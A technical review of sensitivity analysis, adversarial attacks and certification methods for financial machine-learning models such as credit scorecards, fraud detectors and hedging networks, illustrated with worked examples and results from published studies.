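# Sensitivity analysis, adversarial training and hybrid methods for certifying the robustness of financial models

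## Financial models, altered inputs and the meaning of a robustness guarantee

Banks, lenders and trading firms use machine-learning models to decide who gets a loan, which card payments to block and how much of an asset to hold against a risk. Such a model is a function with parameters fitted to past data. It turns a row of numbers and categories into a score, and the firm's software turns the score into an action, often without human review. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes these models as increasingly the primary decision engines of the systems they belong to, whereas earlier models only assisted human analysts.

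The inputs to a financial model can be wrong or can change. An applicant may overstate income, a clerk may misplace a decimal point, a fraudster may switch to another phone, and prices may stop behaving as they did in the training data. A model is robust if its output stays acceptable under changes like these. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when an input changes. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs altered to make it fail, and hybrid methods add a mathematical proof that no alteration within stated limits can change the decision. All of these methods require specifying exactly which input changes to consider.

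### What goes into the models, and what alters it

A credit-scoring model uses a loan application to estimate whether the borrower will repay. Much of the public research uses records from Lending Club, an American platform that matched individual borrowers with investors. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) use 396,030 of its loans in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. The inputs include the loan amount, the interest rate, the borrower's income and debts, and the stated purpose of the loan. The output is a probability of repayment, which a threshold turns into "repaid" or "default". The researchers judge that an applicant could plausibly manipulate six inputs: annual income, the ratio of debt to income, the card balance, the share of the card limit in use, the purpose and the postal code.

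Schwab and Kriebel (2026) find that small, neutral changes to the wording of a borrower's loan description can substantially alter the output of models that read text. Inputs can also be wrong by accident. The Lending Club records contain a debt-to-income ratio of 9,999 and a card utilisation of 892 per cent, which look more like data errors than deliberate manipulation.

A fraud detection model receives the amount of a payment, the card type, the device and similar details, and returns a score. A high score blocks the payment. The person who supplies the input may well be the adversary. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) study about 600,000 transactions and assume that a fraudster can change the card type, the email domain and the device type, each at a price.

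Hedging is the odd one out. A bank that sells a call option, a contract giving the buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed "strike" price, owes more as the asset's price rises, so it holds some of the asset as an offset. *Deep Hedging* (2018) proposed that a neural network choose the size of the holding in markets where trading costs money. In the version in *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions* (2026), the network receives the price relative to the strike, the time left and the current position, and returns the next position qᵢ. The loss at the end is

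L = D × max(S − K, 0) − Σ qᵢ × (change in the discounted price over period i),

where S is the final price, K the strike and D the discount factor. The first term is the bank's debt to the option's buyer and the second is the gain on its holdings. Training lowers the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses, with added penalties for trading.

A hedging network can fail even if nobody tampers with its inputs. Developers often train the network on simulated prices, and *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (2026) observes that they frequently test it on simulated prices too. A bank can learn little from such tests about how the network would perform in a market that departs from the simulation. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) treats the threat as a shift in the probability distribution of prices. Protection then has to cover an ambiguity set,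 which is a collection of such distributions. The definitions are simpler for loan and payment models, whose output is yes or no.

### Perturbation sets, threat models and certificates

Write x for an input row whose features all run from 0 to 1, and F(x) for the model's decision on it. The perturbation set P(x) is the collection of altered versions of x that an analysis allows, x itself included. The plainest choice is a box, in which every feature may move by at most ε:

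P(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i }.

The model is locally robust at x if its decision is the same across the whole set:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in P(x).

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) give essentially this definition in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They add that researchers agree on it for classifiers, but that for models with continuous outputs (a hedging network, for example) the definition depends on how the output is used. Because this robustness is local, showing that a model is robust at one applicant's row does not imply that it is robust at the next applicant's.

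Every perturbation set rests on a threat model, which is the set of assumptions about who changes the inputs, which features they can change, by how much, and what they know of the model. A "white-box" attacker has the model's parameters, while a "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and look at the results. This knowledge strongly affects the results of a test, because a better-informed attacker searches better. A proof over the whole of P(x) holds whatever the attacker knows, because it covers every altered row in that set, including any produced by typing errors.

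A feasible change is one that respects the rules of the data. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, collect those rules in a set of formulas, Ω, and let the attacker touch only some of the features. Added to the box, these restrictions give

P(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each alterable feature i, x′ⱼ = xⱼ for each fixed feature j, and x′ satisfies Ω }.

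A certificate is a proof that a stated property, usually local robustness, holds over all of P(x). *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of such proofs for neural networks, expresses the task as finding the smallest margin over P(x), where the margin is the correct class's score minus a rival's. If the smallest margin is above zero, no allowed change can flip the decision. A sound certifier never certifies an input that is not robust, but it may fail to certify one that is, because many proof methods compute only a cautious estimate of the smallest margin. Some certificates also hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent. A certificate is a theorem about a model and a perturbation set, and does not amount to a regulator's approval, which is a legal judgement about whether a firm may use the model.

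### Why financial tables differ from images

Researchers developed most of these ideas on photographs, where every input is the same kind of quantity, a pixel, and a change is "small" if the eye misses it. Kireev and colleagues argue that this definition does not suit tables, where one column may hold a salary, the next an age and the next a marital status. It makes no sense to ask whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, and a fraudster would not care. They therefore replace distance with cost, so that P(x) contains the feasible rows an adversary can reach within a budget. A change from 200 dollars to 2,000 then counts if the adversary can afford it, however visible it is.

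Even for plain numbers, a small distance on the 0-to-1 scale can represent a large change in the original units. Recorded incomes in the Lending Club subset run from 0 to about 8.7 million dollars, with a median of 64,000. If incomes were scaled on that full range, a change of 0.05 would be about 435,000 dollars. Niewzwaag and colleagues filter out implausible values when preparing the data, but the arithmetic is a good reason to convert any quoted radius back into money before judging whether it is small or large.

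Then there are the fields that an applicant cannot touch, and the fields that formulas tie together. In their version of the Lending Club data, with 47 input features, Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 features as fixed because the platform controls them, and write down 94 limits on values and 10 relationships between features. One relationship gives the monthly instalment I from the loan amount A, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

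I = A × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of 12,000 dollars over 36 months at 1 per cent a month has an instalment of 398.57 dollars. Changing the amount to 11,000 dollars without changing the instalment produces a data row for a loan that cannot exist.

Search methods borrowed from image research often produce rows that break the rules. Simonetto and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, a standard method that follows the slope of the model's error, on 4,000 loan applications. It changed the model's decision on 22 per cent of them, but none of the altered rows obeyed the rules. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) reports that up to 82 per cent of the rows the same method produced from network-intrusion and phishing data broke a rule. Simonetto's doctoral thesis, written in collaboration with the bank BGL BNP Paribas, calls obeying the rules a necessary condition for an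 altered row to occur in reality. The condition is not sufficient, because an applicant may have no way to bring about a row that satisfies every formula.

Research groups also differ widely on which inputs they treat as alterable. Niewzwaag and colleagues let the applicant change six inputs. Kireev and colleagues, using a set of 300,000 home-loan applications, allow changes to 28 of 33 inputs and, for simplicity, treat them as independent of one another. The success rates from these two studies therefore cannot be compared.

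Local robustness counts every changed answer as a failure. This is mostly reasonable for images, since an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. But an applicant who actually pays off a card balance may have become a better risk, in which case the lender should change its answer. For credit, local robustness therefore makes sense only over changes that should not matter, such as misstatements and errors, and someone has to decide which changes those are.

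### A scorecard worked by hand

For a linear model all of this fits on a page. Take a scorecard with three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

z = −0.3 + 2.0 × income − 1.0 × debt ratio − 0.5 × card utilisation.

The lender approves if z is above 0. An applicant at (0.40, 0.50, 0.30) has z = −0.3 + 0.80 − 0.50 − 0.15 = −0.15, so the lender refuses.

Suppose every feature may move by up to ε. The most helpful alteration raises income by ε and lowers the other two by ε, which adds 2.0ε + 1.0ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε to the score. Nothing else in the box adds more. So the refusal stands for as long as 3.5ε is at most 0.15, that is, up to ε = 0.15/3.5, or about 0.043. The same reasoning works for any linear model with weights w₁ to wₙ:

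safe radius = |z| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This radius is exact. Up to it there is a proof, and just beyond it there is an actual altered application that gets the loan. Nonlinear models have no such formula in general, which is why certifying them takes solvers, bounds or random noise.

If the lender verifies income with the employer, so that nobody can alter it, the weight of 2.0 drops out of the sum and the radius rises to 0.15/1.5 = 0.10, even though the model and the applicant are the same. At ε = 0.05, the two threat models lead to opposite results. When income can be altered, the row (0.45, 0.45, 0.25) scores 0.025 and is approved. When income is fixed, the highest achievable score is −0.075, which is still a rejection. A claim of robustness at 0.05 is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the perturbation set.

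A certificate for a large set covers every smaller set inside it, so a lender who has proved robustness over the plain box can ignore the formulas that link the features. But a certificate is unsafe if its set leaves out changes that can happen. Suppose an analyst assumes that only income can be altered and holds the debt ratio fixed. The applicant then needs to add more than 0.075 to income to be approved, an overstatement of nearly 19 per cent. But the debt ratio is debt divided by income, so it falls when the stated income rises. If both scales start at zero, an overstatement of 13 per cent moves income to 0.452, the debt ratio to about 0.442 and the score to about 0.01, and the lender approves. The analyst's certificate misses this case because it covers only rows where income changes and the debt ratio does not, which cannot occur.

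Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, distinguish testing on perturbed samples from formal evaluation, and the scorecard illustrates the difference. At ε = 0.05, with all three features open to alteration, the rows that win approval fill 1/384 of the box, in one corner. A tester who tries 100 random alterations has a 77 per cent chance of missing every failure. A directed search would find that corner here, but it can also miss failures on a complicated model.

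### Counting over a whole test set

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test cases that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. This is the figure a lender would like to have, and for most models nobody can compute it, so researchers close in on it from two sides. Accuracy under attack is the accuracy on the altered inputs that a particular search found. Certified accuracy is the share of cases that the model both classifies correctly and provably keeps the same across the set. The order is

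certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack, and robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) states the same two bounds on worst-case accuracy. In an invented example, a model classifies 820 of 1,000 loans correctly, a search finds altered inputs that make it misclassify 120 of those, and a certifier proves 610 robust. Robust accuracy then lies between 61 and 70 per cent. For the 90 loans that make up the difference, there is neither a known failure nor a proof. A stronger attack can later lower the upper bound, which is why Mangal and colleagues describe accuracy under attack as contingent on the time of assessment.

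The attack bound holds only if the search stays inside the perturbation set, because a search that leaves the set can produce "failures" that the set doesn't allow. The search must also leave an input unaltered if the model already misclassifies it. If it doesn't, the bound still holds but becomes loose, because the search may accidentally push a misclassified loan into the right class. Accuracy under attack can then even exceed clean accuracy.

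With certificates that hold only with a stated probability, the lower bound carries that same small chance of error.

Accuracy of any kind is a poor measure of a model when one outcome is rare. About 80 per cent of the Lending Club loans were fully repaid, so a rule that approves every loan is right 80 per cent of the time. Because its answer never depends on the input, the rule is locally robust everywhere, and its clean, robust and certified accuracy are all 80 per cent, but it catches no defaults. Credit studies therefore report default recall, the share of actual defaults that the model flagged. The three models that Niewzwaag and colleagues trained on unaltered data have a clean accuracy of 0.82 to 0.83, only slightly above that of the approve-everybody rule, but a default recall of about 0.76.

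They also report an AUC of about 0.90 for their models. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on where the lender sets the approval threshold. Simonetto and colleagues trained their network on a different extract of Lending Club data, after removing everything unknown at the time of the loan request, and it reached an AUC of only 0.72. They warn that most of the prepared versions of the data in circulation include inputs that reveal the outcome. The two groups used different loans and features, so the gap proves nothing by itself, but an AUC of 0.90 for predicting loan defaults deserves some suspicion.

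## Sensitivity analysis: measuring how outputs respond to inputs

Methods of sensitivity analysis range from those that evaluate the model a few dozen times and support only modest conclusions to computationally intensive ones that prove results about every possible applicant. Much of the difference lies in which combinations of input changes a method examines, and the three-feature scorecard is enough to show why that matters.

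### One feature at a time

The analyst moves one feature up and then down by a fixed amount, records the score each time, and restores the feature before going on to the next. With n features this takes 2n + 1 evaluations per applicant, or 95 for a loan application with 47 features.

The scorecard gives income a weight of 2.0, the debt ratio −1.0 and card utilisation −0.5, and the refused applicant, with an income of 0.40, scored −0.15. With a budget of 0.05 per feature, the most helpful changes have these effects:

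| Change | Shift in score | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up 0.05 | 0.100 | −0.050 | Refuse |
| Debt ratio down 0.05 | 0.050 | −0.100 | Refuse |
| Card utilisation down 0.05 | 0.025 | −0.125 | Refuse |
| All three together | 0.175 | 0.025 | Approve |

An applicant who misstates three features on the same form can overturn a refusal with a margin of 0.15, even if changing any one feature shifts the model's output by at most 0.10. An analyst who tests only one feature at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the refusal is safe.

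For a linear model, the analyst can find the combined effect of several changes by adding up their separate effects. This fails when features interact. Suppose a model approves a loan only if income is at least 0.5 and the debt ratio is at most 0.5, and an applicant has an income of 0.48 and a debt ratio of 0.52. Raising income by 0.05 or lowering the debt ratio by 0.05 doesn't change the decision, so the separate effects add up to zero, but making both changes leads to approval. A small effect in a one-at-a-time test therefore shows only that the tested change has little effect on that applicant when the other features stay fixed.

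### Gradients and elasticities

The gradient is the list of the output's slopes, one per feature, at the applicant's row. For a neural network, one backward pass through the network gives all of them, at a cost comparable to a few ordinary evaluations. An elasticity rescales a slope into percentages:

elasticity of f in feature i = (∂f/∂xᵢ) × xᵢ / f(x).

If the lender turns the score into a probability with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the applicant above has a probability of 0.463 and an income elasticity of 0.43, so raising the stated income by 1 per cent raises the probability by about 0.43 per cent. Elasticities make a column in dollars comparable with a column in years, but they have no meaning for categories such as the purpose of a loan.

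A small slope at one point is weak evidence that the output will change little nearby. For example, a model might approve an applicant when its output, σ(200(x − 0.44)) for a feature x, is above 0.5. At x = 0.40, the output is 0.0003 and the slope is 0.067, so a linear approximation predicts that increasing x by 0.05 will raise the output by about 0.003. The output actually rises to 0.88, above the approval threshold, because the curve steepens sharply just beyond x = 0.40.

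To get a guarantee, the analyst needs a limit on the slope everywhere in the perturbation set. Let Lᵢ be a number that the absolute slope in feature i never exceeds anywhere in the box. Then, for a model without jumps,

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L₁|x′₁ − x₁| + … + Lₙ|x′ₙ − xₙ|.

If the right-hand side stays below the margin for every allowed change, no such change can flip the decision. On the scorecard the slopes are the same everywhere, so the gradient supplies the limits, and 3.5 × 0.05 = 0.175 is the exact worst case. On the steep curve the largest slope is 50, so a move of 0.05 can change the output by at most 2.5. That far exceeds the margin, so the analyst correctly gets no certificate. Such limits on the slope are called Lipschitz bounds, and finding useful ones for a large network is a separate problem.

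None of this applies to decision trees. A tree puts an applicant through a series of comparisons, such as whether income is below 0.5, ending at a leaf that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) note that such ensembles are in routine use, especially in finance, and that the thresholds divide the input space into regions where the output is constant. The gradient is therefore zero inside every region and undefined at the boundaries, so it is the same for an applicant just below a decisive threshold as for one far from it.

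Derivative-based global sensitivity measures average squared slopes over the input space. *Derivative-based Shapley value for global sensitivity analysis and machine learning explainability* (Duan and Ökten, 2023) discusses them alongside other global methods. For a tree ensemble, that average is also zero, even if income determines most loan decisions. Estimating the slope from a small finite step instead gives either zero or an arbitrary number that grows as the step shrinks.

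### Variance-based indices

Sobol indices avoid slopes altogether, so they work on trees as well as networks. The analyst draws applicants at random from a chosen distribution and asks how much of the variance in the output Y comes from each feature. For feature i, the first-order index Sᵢ and the total index Tᵢ are

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the features except i. The first-order index gives the share of the variance that remains after averaging over everything but feature i. The total index gives the share still unexplained when every other feature is known, so it includes the effects that feature i has in combination with others. If Y = (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), with both features uniform between 0 and 1, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1. An analyst who computed only the first-order indices would discard the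 two features that determine everything.

Analysts can rarely calculate the indices exactly, so they estimate them by random sampling, as *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) does for neural networks. A common method is to draw two tables of N random applicants, then make one further table per feature by swapping a single column between them. For n features, this takes N(n + 2) model evaluations. With 47 features and N = 1,000, that is 49,000 evaluations, which takes little computation for a scoring model.

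A variable with a small total index can still matter for robustness. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), which covers image classifiers and other models, treats such a variable as unimportant for explaining the decision. That is reasonable for explanation but can mislead when assessing robustness. On the scorecard, with all features independent and uniform, income accounts for 76 per cent of the variance in the score, the debt ratio for 19 per cent and card utilisation for under 5 per cent. Yet for the refused applicant, moving income and the debt ratio by 0.05 each brings the score exactly to 0, which is still a refusal. Moving card utilisation as well raises the score above 0, and the loan is approved.

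Rare failures barely affect the total index because it is an average. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants, and one feature can change the decision for only one applicant in a thousand, with approval and rejection equally likely in those cases. The feature's total index is then 0.001. In the Lending Club data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, one in a thousand would be about 400 borrowers.

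*A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) states that Sobol's decomposition requires independent, uncorrelated inputs. Loan data violate this assumption because formulas link several columns of a loan application. Sampling each column separately creates impossible borrowers that influence the result. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses four indices per feature instead of two, so that an analyst can separate a feature's own influence from the influence it has through correlation with other features.

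### Random joint perturbation

Randomly changing all the features at once tests combinations of values around those of real applicants. Awadid and Robert describe this procedure for industrial models. The engineer first sets the largest tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour at a given intensity of perturbation, then perturbs the test set at that intensity and compares the results with those on unaltered data. The model passes if the deviation is within the tolerance. If the deviation is slightly too large, the engineer lowers the intensity until the model passes, to find how much perturbation it can tolerate. If the deviation is far too large, there is little point in continuing. Awadid and Robert report trials on welding inspection and demand forecasting, but confidentiality prevents them from publishing the detailed results.

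A lender could use the same procedure with a tolerance such as "default recall may fall by at most two percentage points when every numerical input moves at random by up to 0.02".

Each random draw requires one evaluation, and the conclusion is statistical. If 1,000 independent draws around an applicant produce no flip, the analyst can state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the altered rows in the box would flip the decision. On the scorecard, 1 in 384 altered rows (0.26 per cent) flips the decision, so 1,000 draws can miss every failing row. About 1,150 draws give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

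The failing corner shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. In a linear model with ten equally weighted features and the same ratio of margin to worst-case shift as in the scorecard, failures fill roughly one part in 100 million of the box, so random testing would almost never find them. This matters little for typing errors, which are also unlikely to land there, but it matters for fraud because a fraudster chooses changes deliberately.

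### Formal sensitivity verification

Formal sensitivity verification replaces sampling with an exhaustive search. The user names a few features. A solver then either finds two inputs that differ only in those features and receive opposite decisions, or proves that no such pair exists anywhere in the input space. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, built such a method for ensembles that add up their trees. Let A be the set of named features and c(x) the sum of the tree outputs. The ensemble is (p, A)-sensitive if there are inputs x and x′, equal in every feature outside A, such that

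σ(c(x)) ≥ 0.5 + p and σ(c(x′)) ≤ 0.5 − p.

The number p excludes cases in which the model was nearly undecided. At p = 0.15, the value used in the experiments, the search looks for a jump from at least 65 per cent to at most 35 per cent. *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, a set of slides by Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues on the same work, illustrates the problem with two loan applicants. Both are men aged 25, and one spends 55,000 while the other spends 50,000, but the model confidently gives them opposite answers. The example does not come from a lender's model.

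Unlike a test of local robustness, this check covers every possible applicant and lets the named features change by any amount while the rest stay fixed. It therefore suits features that should not settle a decision by themselves, such as a postal code, but not features such as income, which a lender would want to be able to change the outcome.

The search is possible because an ensemble has a finite number of distinct cases. For each threshold in the trees, a yes-or-no variable records which side an input falls on. The encoding has two copies of these variables, one per input, and forces the copies to agree outside A. Other constraints trace each input's path through every tree and add up the values of the leaves it reaches. A pseudo-Boolean solver, which handles arithmetic constraints on yes-or-no variables, then looks for an assignment that satisfies all the constraints.

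The encoding rounds the leaf values to whole numbers, always in the direction that makes a pair easier to find. A result of "no pair" therefore proves that none exists. A reported pair may fall slightly short of the requested confidence. For 100 trees at the precision used in the experiments, its confidence may be about 63 against 37 per cent.

A pass at p = 0.15 still allows less confident flips, such as from 0.55 to 0.45. Two features can also pass individually but fail when changed together. For example, changing the postal code might lower a probability from 0.70 to 0.50, and changing the loan's purpose might then lower it to 0.30. If the check rules out every flip, however unconfident, features that pass individually also pass together, because any joint change is a series of single changes, none of which can flip the decision. One-at-a-time testing around a single applicant doesn't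 guarantee this because it never examines the intermediate rows in that series.

Ahmad and colleagues prove that verifying sensitivity is NP-complete even for a single named feature and trees of depth 3, so no known method is fast on every model. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is hard even when each tree makes only one comparison. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to exactly k. For each number in the list, one tree adds either that number or 0 to the score. A last tree, on the named feature, adds either −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5. Switching the named feature flips the sign of the score only when the chosen numbers total k, so anyone who could always verify sensitivity quickly could also solve subset-sum quickly.

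Although the problem is hard in general, it can still be tractable in practice. Ahmad and colleagues' tool took about 6 seconds per feature on a 20-tree diabetes model. On a 100-tree physics model, it averaged 20 minutes, and at least one feature exceeded the one-hour limit. Varshney and colleagues report handling ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8.

They also point out that such searches can find failures on unrealistic inputs. In one of their examples, an ensemble trained on handwritten digits changes its answer from 3 to 8 between two images that are both meaningless blobs. A credit model could likewise fail only on a combination of income, age and debt that no borrower has. Their tool steers the search towards pairs that resemble the training data, in part by excluding regions with little training data. This makes the reported failures more useful, but passing the test no longer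 rules out failures in the excluded regions.

### Glitches in tree ensembles

Any lender with a cut-off will approve one applicant and refuse another who is almost identical, so a decision that flips after a small change in input is not always a fault. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a more suspicious pattern, in which the output changes and then changes back as one feature rises. In the paper's example, a college rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

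Formally, take three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in feature i, with x in the middle. They form a glitch of magnitude at least α if the output at x lies above both outer outputs or below both, and

min( |f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)| ) / |x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ| ≥ α.

If a model gives the same decision at both ends of a range but a different one somewhere between, an analyst who tests only the ends will miss the glitch. A lender can rule out such glitches for income by restricting the model in training so that its output can only rise with income.

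Chandra and colleagues search for glitches with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program contains three copies of the ensemble, one for each input, and requires the decision to change at the middle input and change back at the third. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Their tool still solved most cases with ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half.

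In a breast cancer model, the predicted probability of malignancy fell from 0.80 to 0.29 and climbed back to 0.71 within a narrow range of one cell measurement. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. In a diabetes model, 389 of the 392 robustness violations found around sampled test rows occurred where nearby training data contained opposite outcomes, which suggests genuine boundaries. The same sampling found only 23 glitches.

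The financial evidence comes from a bankruptcy prediction model with 200 trees and 16 features, published on the data-science site Kaggle. The tool found a glitch in every feature, taking 39 seconds per feature on average. However, the minimum magnitude was only 0.001, so even very slight oscillations around the cut-off counted as glitches. The search also covered the whole input space, including company accounts that may never occur, and Chandra and colleagues report no review by credit specialists. They suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but have not yet tested this.

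### Sensitivity tests in bank model validation

Model validators, who check a bank's models independently of the developers, must use such findings to decide whether to accept or reject a model. A single sensitive pair is a poor reason to reject one, since almost any large ensemble is likely to have some. Naik and colleagues therefore count the sensitive regions of the input space. A region is sensitive if crossing at most d thresholds in the named features, with everything else fixed, changes the output by more than a chosen gap G. In their worked example, two trees divide the space into nine regions, two of which are sensitive.

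Exact counting is usually too slow, so the paper's tool, XCount, estimates the count by sampling. Its estimate lies within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, and the paper sets both ε and δ to 0.1. In the paper's example, a regulator allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 per cent of the input space. An estimate of 0.8 per cent would put the true share between 0.73 and 0.89 per cent, with at least 90 per cent probability, and the model would pass. An estimate of 0.95 per cent would be inconclusive, because the true share could be as high as 1.06 per cent.

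The rule is hypothetical, but Naik and colleagues thank five managers at the State Bank of India, several of them data scientists, for discussions and feedback. They do not report that the bank has applied XCount to its own models. Scale would be one difficulty, because XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each, against 721 for the best alternative, and solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

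A validator would also have to work out how many customers 1 per cent of the input space represents, because the count gives every region the same weight, whether it contains thousands of applicants or none. A model could pass with 0.5 per cent of its regions sensitive even if half of the bank's applicants fell inside them.

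## Searching for harmful inputs under financial constraints

A directed search uses information about the model to look for failures that random changes to the inputs often miss. Analysts use these searches to test models, and adversarial training runs one on each batch of training data.

The search needs a number to push upwards. The usual choice is the loss ℓ, which measures how far the model's output f(x) is from the correct answer y. If a model gives a borrower a probability p of repaying, the standard loss is −ln p when the borrower repaid and −ln(1 − p) when the borrower defaulted. The task is to

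maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in P(x).

Suppose the scorecard's refused applicant, whose predicted probability of repayment is 0.463, would in fact default. The scorecard's loss for this applicant is then −ln(1 − 0.463) = 0.62. The lender approves applicants with a predicted probability above 0.5, so an alteration gets the loan approved once it raises the scorecard's loss above −ln 0.5, or 0.69.

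### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a single move. Close to x, the loss changes by roughly g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where gᵢ is the slope of the loss in feature i and δᵢ is the change in that feature. If no feature may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when every feature moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓℓ(f(x), y)).

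Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the slopes after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓℓ(f(xᵗ), y)) ).

The projection Π moves any row outside the perturbation set to the nearest row inside it. For a box, it clips each feature to its limits. One PGD step with α = ε is the same as FGSM.

Recalculating the slopes helps when they change sign along the way. For example, suppose a model with one feature, x, approves applicants when z = 0.3 − 1000(x − 0.42)² is above 0. An applicant at 0.40 has z = −0.1 and is refused. With ε = 0.05, FGSM moves the applicant to 0.45, where z is −0.6 and the model still refuses. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches 0.41 after one step, where z is 0.2 and the model approves.

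In logistic regression the slopes never change sign. The model is f(x) = σ(z), where z is a weighted sum of the features with weights w, and the gradient of the loss is

∇ₓℓ = (σ(z) − y) × w.

Since σ(z) lies between 0 and 1, the factor σ(z) − y is always positive when y = 0 and always negative when y = 1. PGD therefore moves each feature in the same direction at every step until it reaches the corner that FGSM reaches in one step. For the refused applicant, the gradient is 0.463 × (2.0, −1.0, −0.5), with signs (+, −, −). FGSM with ε = 0.05 moves to (0.45, 0.45, 0.25), the corner where the model approves the application. PGD with steps of 0.01 gets there in five steps.

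That corner is the exact worst case in the box, so for logistic regression and a plain box, a failed FGSM attack proves robustness. FGSM and PGD are therefore not independent tests of such a model. Niewzwaag and colleagues attack a logistic regression and two neural networks. On the logistic regression, the two methods must agree if they use the same radius and PGD takes enough steps.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks for the shortest move that changes the decision. It treats the model as linear around the current row, steps to where that linear model's score would be zero, and repeats until the decision flips. For a yes-or-no model with score z, each step is

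δ = −z × ∇z / ‖∇z‖²,

where ‖∇z‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. On the scorecard this sum is 5.25, so the step is (0.057, −0.029, −0.014), and a slightly longer one wins approval. Income has moved by more than 0.05, so this row lies outside the box with ε = 0.05, even though that box contains a failure. An analyst who ran DeepFool and discarded rows outside the box would wrongly report that the attack had failed at 0.05.

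### Keeping the altered rows feasible

These methods need several changes to work on financial tables. Fixed fields are the easiest to handle because the analyst can multiply each step by a mask that is 1 for features the applicant can alter and 0 for the rest.

Data types take more work, because a gradient step can produce impossible values, such as 2.4 dependants or a card that is 70 per cent debit. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, corrected such values during the search. They rounded whole-number fields and set negative amounts to zero in fields that cannot be negative. A category with several options usually has one column per option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others ("one-hot" coding). They put the 1 in the column with the highest value. On a German set of 1,000 loan applications, 87 per cent of the values that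 one standard attack generated were impossible before these corrections. Afterwards none were, and the attack still succeeded on every application.

Rounding categories prevents a search with a radius below 0.5 from changing them. For example, if a loan's purpose has the code (1, 0, 0), a box with ε = 0.05 allows at most (0.95, 0.05, 0.05), which rounds back to the original purpose. A test that should cover category changes therefore has to try the alternatives directly.

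When the search changes one feature, a repair step must recalculate the features that depend on it. For example, if the search lowers a loan from 12,000 to 11,000 dollars, with 36 months and 1 per cent a month unchanged, the repair step recalculates the instalment from 398.57 to 365.36 dollars. The timing of this repair matters because it can undo the attack. Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD to the end and then used a solver to look for a nearby row that obeyed the rules. This never succeeded on the Lending Club data, because either the solver found no such row within the distance limit or the repaired row no longer changed the decision.

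They therefore made the rules part of the objective. Each rule becomes a penalty that is zero when the row obeys it and grows with the violation. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), by Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, gives the example that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber the borrower's total accounts. The penalty is max(0, open − total), so 12 open accounts out of 10 cost 2. The constrained version of PGD, C-PGD, maximises

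ℓ(f(x′), y) − the sum of the penalties,

and repairs features whose rules have no usable slope. It succeeded on 9.85 per cent of the loan applications, where plain PGD had produced no feasible success at all.

An evolutionary search, MoEvA2, did far better, reaching 97.48 per cent on the same neural network. It starts with many copies of the original application, which obeys every rule. In each generation it combines pairs of rows, randomly changes some of their alterable features, and compares the results on the model's score, the distance from the original and the total penalty. It favours rows that no other row beats on all three. Because it needs only the model's outputs, it also works on models without gradients, such as a random forest, against which it succeeded on 41.51 per cent of the applications.

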